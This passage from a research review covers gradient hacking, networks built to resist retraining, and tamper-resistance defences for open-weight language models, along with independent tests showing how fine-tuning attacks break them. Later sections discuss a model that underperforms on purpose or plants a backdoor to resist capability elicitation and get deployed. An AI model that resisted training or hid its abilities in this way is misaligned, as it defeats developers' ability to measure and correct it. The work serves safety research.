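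Blocking those directions during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Both measures relied on the same alignment scores, so the second result isn't independent of the first. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented training from changing a related set of directions in the weights. This made the model less inclined to misbehave, but its score for depicting a bad character on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. When random directions were blocked instead, the score was 9.56.

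Attempts to separate the disposition from the ability to portray it also failed, although that test had limited statistical power. Costa and Vicente's *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes a related link, that emergent misalignment involves losing some of the ability to simulate distinct and consistent characters.

Nadaf also measured the curvature of the loss along the weight directions. None was flat, and their total curvature was about seven times that of a matched random set. This fits the shared-machinery argument, which requires that small steps in these directions raise the loss. But Nadaf had derived the directions from the weight changes in models that fine-tuning had already made misaligned, so the curvature evidently didn't stop training from moving along them when doing so reduced the loss on new data. Measuring curvature in selected directions also doesn't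 show what happens when all the other weights adjust at the same time.

The ability in these experiments is very close to the disposition, so it isn't surprising that a model less inclined to be reckless is also worse at playing a reckless character. A guard would need to be tied to something the training task uses heavily, such as reasoning.

Some studies hint at wider side effects. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) and *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) both state their main findings in their titles, and the second is evidence against a clean separation inside the network. However, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) found side effects that had little to do with ability. It compared two models with versions whose tendency to refuse requests had been removed. Given identical evidence about share prices, the altered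 versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one case and 7.4 in the other, but their ability to follow instructions hardly changed. Dispositions can therefore be linked to each other without being linked to ability.

Entanglement may also grow with task difficulty. *Do capabilities generalize across propensities* trained models on pairs of tasks, each with its own answer style, then asked them to swap the styles. A change of formatting or tone made almost no difference on simple tasks but made the model substantially worse at chess puzzles, where the gap widened late in training. The chess task differed in other ways too, and the models increasingly ignored the instruction to switch styles. Still, if the pattern holds, easy tasks will make dispositions look more separable from abilities than they are in the kind of model the shared-machinery argument is about.

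### What would decide between the positions

A decisive experiment would need a model whose disposition to fail developed alongside its abilities, rather than in a short round of fine-tuning at the end. Toy networks probably can't settle the question, because they have no general ability for a guard to share, as the argument's proponent recognised.

Researchers would stop rewarding the disposition, continue ordinary training, and track the disposition and the loss on the normal task. If the disposition faded while performance remained steady, its tie to the model's abilities would be too weak to protect the guard. One training run with this result is enough to refute the claim for that model, but failing to find one might only mean that the methods were poor.

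If removing the disposition also lowered performance, the next step would be to retrain the model on the ordinary task alone. If it regained its ability without the disposition, as the Qwen model that had learned to cheat did, the loss was a side effect of how the researchers removed the disposition. If the shared-machinery argument is right, the ability and the guard would always come back together.

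## Experiments with networks made to resist retraining

Nobody appears to have run that experiment, but researchers have tried the simpler one of deliberately making a network that resists retraining. Some built theirs by hand, one used an automated search, and others added a stage of training to a language model.

No one has built a successful example by hand. The discussion behind *Obstacles to gradient hacking* ended without one, and later attempts to build even toy examples also failed. These failures are weak evidence that it can't be done, because the builders may have lacked the right idea. An automated search can try arrangements that nobody would think of.

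### A network that could not learn a sine wave

Pope (2021), in *Meta learning to gradient hack*, searched for starting weights with which a network would compute f(x) = 1 and continue to do so after being trained on f(x) = sin(x). The network had four layers of sizes 256, 128, 64 and 64.

The search relied on training being differentiable, which lets a program calculate how a small change to the starting weights would change the result of a short run. In each cycle, Pope's program trained the network on the sine function for 70 to 120 steps, measured how far the result was from f(x) = 1, and adjusted the starting weights to reduce that distance. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer round of training improves the starting point for an inner one. The outer loss also included the network's distance from f(x) = 1 before the inner training began.

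After 100,000 cycles, the starting weights resisted retraining very well. A randomly initialised network's output began to bend towards the sine curve within 10 steps, whereas the meta-learned network's output stayed flat for all 70 steps of a test run. Its height fell from about 1.68 to about 1.

The output drops because the network's last operation adds a bias, which still gets a gradient. Pope's loss was the average absolute error, so its slope with respect to the bias is exactly 1 while the flat output lies above the whole sine curve. At Pope's learning rate of 0.01, the bias falls by 0.7 in 70 steps, from 1.68 to 0.98. The search had evidently set the initial output too high to compensate for this drop.

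The bias would keep falling if training continued. If the inputs cover whole cycles of the sine evenly, the flat line falls to 0.1 after roughly 410 steps and eventually settles at 0, the median of the curve. The starting weights therefore kept the output flat but did not keep it at 1.

Pope first attributed the resistance to the large weights, some over 100,000, which ordinary training steps would hardly change. Hubinger pointed out that 70 steps was not many and asked what longer training would do. Pope tried 10,000 steps at a learning rate 10,000 times higher, an optimiser that changes weights by a relative amount, and a penalty that brought the weights back to roughly normal sizes. The network still did not learn the sine curve, so Pope withdrew the explanation.

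Gao suggested another way to make a network resist retraining. The network's layers standardise each neuron's total input, multiply it by one trainable number, add a second, and pass the result to a ReLU. If the first number is 0.00001 and the second is −0.01, practically every result is negative, so the ReLUs output zero. The rest of the network can then learn only a constant output. A penalty on large weights would not undo this, because it shrinks both numbers in proportion and leaves the results negative.

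Pope checked the activations and found that Gao was right about the ReLUs, but that the standardising step was not responsible. The last ReLUs received only negative inputs, whatever the value of x, so the network's output was just its final bias.

The search had found a dead region, not a checker. No part of the network detected or responded to changes. A network in this state can learn only constant functions, so the protection also blocked learning that its designer might want. Such a network can also preserve only a constant function, because its output cannot depend on x unless some units are on.

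Pope's choice of task may have made this result more likely. A dead network can compute f(x) = 1 as well as a live one, so the search didn't have to find anything more elaborate. Pope began a reversed experiment, in which the network would start out computing a sine curve and resist learning f(x) = 1. That would have ruled out the shortcut, but Pope posted no results in the discussion, even after another commenter asked for them.

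### Defences for released language models

Most later work of this kind has had a practical aim. Once a company publishes a language model's weights, it cannot control what other people do with them, and a short round of fine-tuning on harmful examples can make the model stop refusing dangerous requests. Several defences try to make such fine-tuning either fail or ruin the model.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed an early method for making models resist retraining in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). They used meta-learning to find weights that keep a model useful for its intended purpose but make it hard to adapt to a harmful task. They wanted misuse to require more computing power, data and skill. Simpler methods that only trained the model to do badly at the harmful task did not increase these requirements much.

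According to Wang and colleagues, this approach looks for weights that are a local optimum for the harmful task. The stability theorem allows weights to remain at such a point. But they also say that the resulting models were vulnerable to large learning rates and large amounts of harmful data. Sufficiently small training steps would never move weights out of a true local minimum, so these models probably sat in shallow minima or in regions where training was merely slow.

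Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues developed a related method for large language models, called TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR starts with a model that has an ordinary safeguard, repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning, and adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard survives. Differentiating through a whole simulated run, as Pope did, may not be feasible for models this large. TAR therefore treats the run as a fixed displacement of the weights, calculates a gradient at the displaced weights and applies it to the original ones. Its success depended heavily on whether the loss rewarded wrong predictions or uncertain ones after the simulated attack.

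Neither method gives the model a part that reads its weights or compares them with a reference. The designers' program simulates retraining before release, and the released model contains only the adjusted weights.

### SEAM and the self-destructive defences of 2025

SEAM, the method described earlier as a kind of coupling, uses a loss with three terms:

L = L₁ + αL₂ + β cos(g_h, g_b).

The first term makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, and the second trains it to refuse harmful requests. In the third term, g_h is the gradient on harmful examples and g_b is the gradient on harmless ones. The cosine is lowest, at −1, when the two gradients point in opposite directions.

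A step of harmful fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg_h, and so changes the loss on harmless examples by about −ηg_h · g_b. If the gradients are opposed, their dot product is negative and the loss on harmless examples rises. The first term strengthens the effect by forcing an attacker to take more steps. Calculating the gradient of the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

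The experiments covered five models with between 3 and 8 billion weights. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, averaged over 20 trials for each attack. Harmfulness is a classifier's score for the model's answers to harmful requests, and ability is the model's average score on general tests.

| Harmful fine-tuning | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, undefended | Ability, SEAM |
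|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| Mild | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| Stronger | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| Strongest | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

An ability score of 26.6% is close to guessing on some of the tests. When Wang and colleagues removed the third term, the attacks no longer damaged general ability, which confirms that opposing the gradients creates the coupling. SEAM also worked against categories of harm absent from its training, where harmfulness reached at most 11.7%.

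SEAM avoids the regress because, unlike a guard, it damages something that the training loss does not measure. Fine-tuning on purely harmful examples does not test general ability, so it creates no pressure to weaken the coupling. Nothing holds the weights in place either, and the model becomes useless as they change.

If the training loss also measured general ability, the coupling would be in the same position as a guard. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood one attack that included performance on harmless tasks in its loss. They left attacks designed specifically to preserve the model's capabilities for future research.

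Another limitation is that SEAM's coupling works from the first step only if the model is some distance from a minimum of its harmless loss. SEAM controls the angle between the gradients, but at the minimum g_b is zero, so the product g_h · g_b in the damage formula is also zero. Near the minimum, the damage would begin more slowly. A smooth penalty has a similar limitation because its slope is zero at its reference value.

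Two other defences from 2025 are meant to make a model destroy itself. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. The model should then collapse if somebody takes a similar step after release. SDD trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text. Fine-tuning must undo this habit to get harmful answers, and the designers intended that to damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

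### How the defences performed in independent tests

Zloczower and colleagues sorted 15 defences into four types by their training losses. One type protects the model against small disturbances, another removes harmful information from its activations, a third prepares it for a short simulated attack, and the last makes harmful learning reduce the model's general ability. Each type relies on a limited description of what a future attacker will do. An attacker who trains for longer can move the weights outside the region this description covers.

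They tested six of these defences, including CTRAP and SDD, on four models. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 by how much they would help with a harmful request. Harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs, by between 0.022 and 0.520, with an average of 0.372. With the fastest training, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

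Self-destruction was often mild. In one run with CTRAP, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52, while the score on general tests fell only from 0.57 to 0.50. A defence called VAA did best, keeping harmfulness below 0.07 on one model throughout the attack. However, that model's general score before the attack was only 0.43, against 0.66 without the defence. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, and VAA might also have failed under a longer attack.

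In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, five of them with published defences. A defence may work only against particular training settings, so they searched for the most damaging settings for each model and attack. They counted an attack only if it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. The worst-case StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 for every model.

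TAR reduced this worst case by 0.12 compared with the undefended version of the same model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, while the undefended one scored about 0.45. Part of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences. Four of them, including SDD, ended with average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Some defences helped against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps with few harmful examples. After tuning, one of them, Booster, reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. This fits Zloczower and colleagues' explanation, since the protection seen against a short attack disappeared under a stronger one.

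Neither group tested SEAM, so the evidence for its much better results comes from its own designers. SEAM uses a different loss from CTRAP and SDD, so their failures do not show that it would fail in the same way.

### Slowing training down

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat resistance as the number of steps an attacker needs. They consider three ways to increase that number: putting the model in a poor local minimum, moving it far from any good solution, or making the loss more sharply curved.

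They reject the first option, which the regress argument points to. They argue that poor minima are rare in large networks and may not always exist, that finding one can be computationally intractable, and that noisy training can escape them. They reject the second option because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for many tasks, and attempts to increase that distance have not worked well.

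Their own method, SpecDef, increases curvature by making selected layers much more sensitive to changes. It also inserts other layers that compensate, so the model's outputs stay the same. The resulting region is badly conditioned, like those described earlier, but far more extreme. For example, if the curvature is 4 million in one direction and 1 in another, training diverges at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate, covering 95% of the distance to the minimum in the shallow direction would take about 6 million steps.

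When Rosati and colleagues increased curvature enough in Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning diverged at every learning rate they tried, although the model's benchmark scores changed by no more than about one point. Optimisers that adapt to curvature did not solve the problem. But the method slows training on harmless data as well as harmful data, so it is as indiscriminate as Pope's dead network. Rosati and colleagues also proved that an attacker who understands a broad class of such methods can restore fast training, using resources that grow linearly with the size of the model.

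They also measured how long earlier defences lasted. In one test, they trained models that had lost hazardous biological knowledge until the models scored above 60% on questions about it. At four of the five learning rates, a TAR model needed between 66 and 126 steps, about three to seven times as many as the undefended original model. At the lowest rate, the TAR model had not reached the target after 510 steps, while the original model needed 93.

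PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), tries to extend protection by simulating longer attacks. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model to give safe answers both at its current weights θ and at θ + δ. The loss is

αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ),

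where L measures errors on safe answers and α is usually 0.5. Reusing the same δ for 1,000 training steps makes the long simulation affordable. The whole process repeats 15 times.

PATCHER is meant to make the model behave safely whatever changes the expected attack makes to its weights, whereas a guard is meant to prevent those changes.

In the main test, an attacker fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful. The PATCHER model then gave harmful answers to 18.2% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training and 91.2% for one trained with TAR. Against one unfamiliar set of harmful examples, the advantage was much smaller, at 71.4% compared with 76.1% for ordinary safety training. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

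The mathematics behind PATCHER shows why length matters. To improve the model's behaviour after T steps of attack, the defender needs to know how that behaviour depends on the starting weights, but PATCHER only estimates this from a simulation of S steps. For a small learning rate η, and S no larger than T, the relative error of the estimated gradient is at most about

η[M₁T + M₂G(T − S)].

Here M₁ and M₂ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Simulating more steps shrinks the second term, and in practice, increasing S from 50 to 300 greatly improved the defence. But the first term grows with T even when the simulation is as long as the real attack, so the bound does not guarantee protection against an attacker who can always train for longer. Neither Hossain's group nor Zloczower's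 tested PATCHER, which appeared after their tests.

### From failed defences to gradient hacking

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* uses the weakness of such defences as evidence about models that might resist training without being designed to. It considers a developer who wants to measure a model's dangerous capabilities before deciding whether to deploy it. Because the model might deliberately underperform, the developer fine-tunes it on questions with known answers, then tests it on new questions from the same source. A model with the goal of being deployed would have a reason to stop this training from revealing its capabilities.

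The argument outlined earlier, that this would be difficult, has three premises:

1. Someone developing tamper-resistant models can do everything that the model could do to resist, and more. The model can affect only its activations and outputs, whereas the developer can also change the training process.
2. The model has roughly human-level ability, so it is not far more intelligent than the developers, who can also use meta-learning.
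3. TAR optimises the weights directly for resistance, with full control of the optimiser and data, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo it.

Either no resistant weights exist, or TAR cannot find them. In both cases, a model acting from the inside should also find it hard to resist retraining. The estimate of several hundred steps matches a review by Casper and colleagues (2025), which Hossain and colleagues cite. The review found that papers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences lasted only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

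Besides its caveat about aims that form early in training, the post acknowledges that current defences may simply be poor, and it limits its conclusion to supervised fine-tuning. One defence, Deep Ignorance, which removes dangerous material from the pretraining data, does last longer. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, its most strictly filtered model had not reached the 60% target after 510 steps at one of the two learning rates they used. The post does not treat this as a counterexample, because filtering data does not seem a plausible way to produce a model with its own aims.

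Commenters disagreed about whether training can always reverse its own effects. One argued, from intuition rather than proof, that SGD resembles Bayesian learning, in which suitable new evidence can undo any earlier conclusion. The same commenter thought that a model might use reinforcement learning to give itself a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Supervised training might then be unable to remove the backdoor unless the developers knew the trigger. Another participant replied that this sounded more like exploration hacking, which they had tried to elicit once without much success.

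A third commenter compared ordinary training to cooling a material, which can leave the material in a state that is hard to reverse. For example, it is unclear what loss would make a network forget a general rule for modular addition.

The backdoor objection has limited force in the case the post considers. The fine-tuning questions and the test questions come from the same source, so training directly covers the behaviour the developer wants to measure. A hidden response to some other trigger would not hide the model's ability on those questions. The experiments by Jang and colleagues described earlier also support the post, since about 100 steps of training on correct solutions restored the performance that their model had been trained to hide.

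The third premise is weaker than it looks, because it depends mainly on one method. A few months later, PATCHER performed far better than TAR, at least in its designers' tests, so TAR's failure probably did not show the limit of what a search can find. SpecDef also suggests that weights highly resistant to ordinary fine-tuning exist, although it adds layers to the model, which a model in training cannot do.

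The first premise is more convincing. Developers can write any weights they like into a network, but a model in training can reach only the weights its updates produce. It would have to influence those updates before it had the protection it was trying to build. The model might have one advantage, since its aims could develop over a whole training run, which is much longer than the runs used to add most defences.

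Even if a model reached highly resistant weights, the kinds of resistance found so far would be hard to hide. A dead network's loss hardly improves, and SpecDef makes training diverge. A large model can normally memorise some of its training answers even if it lacks the ability to work them out, so a developer who saw no improvement on those answers would have reason to suspect interference.
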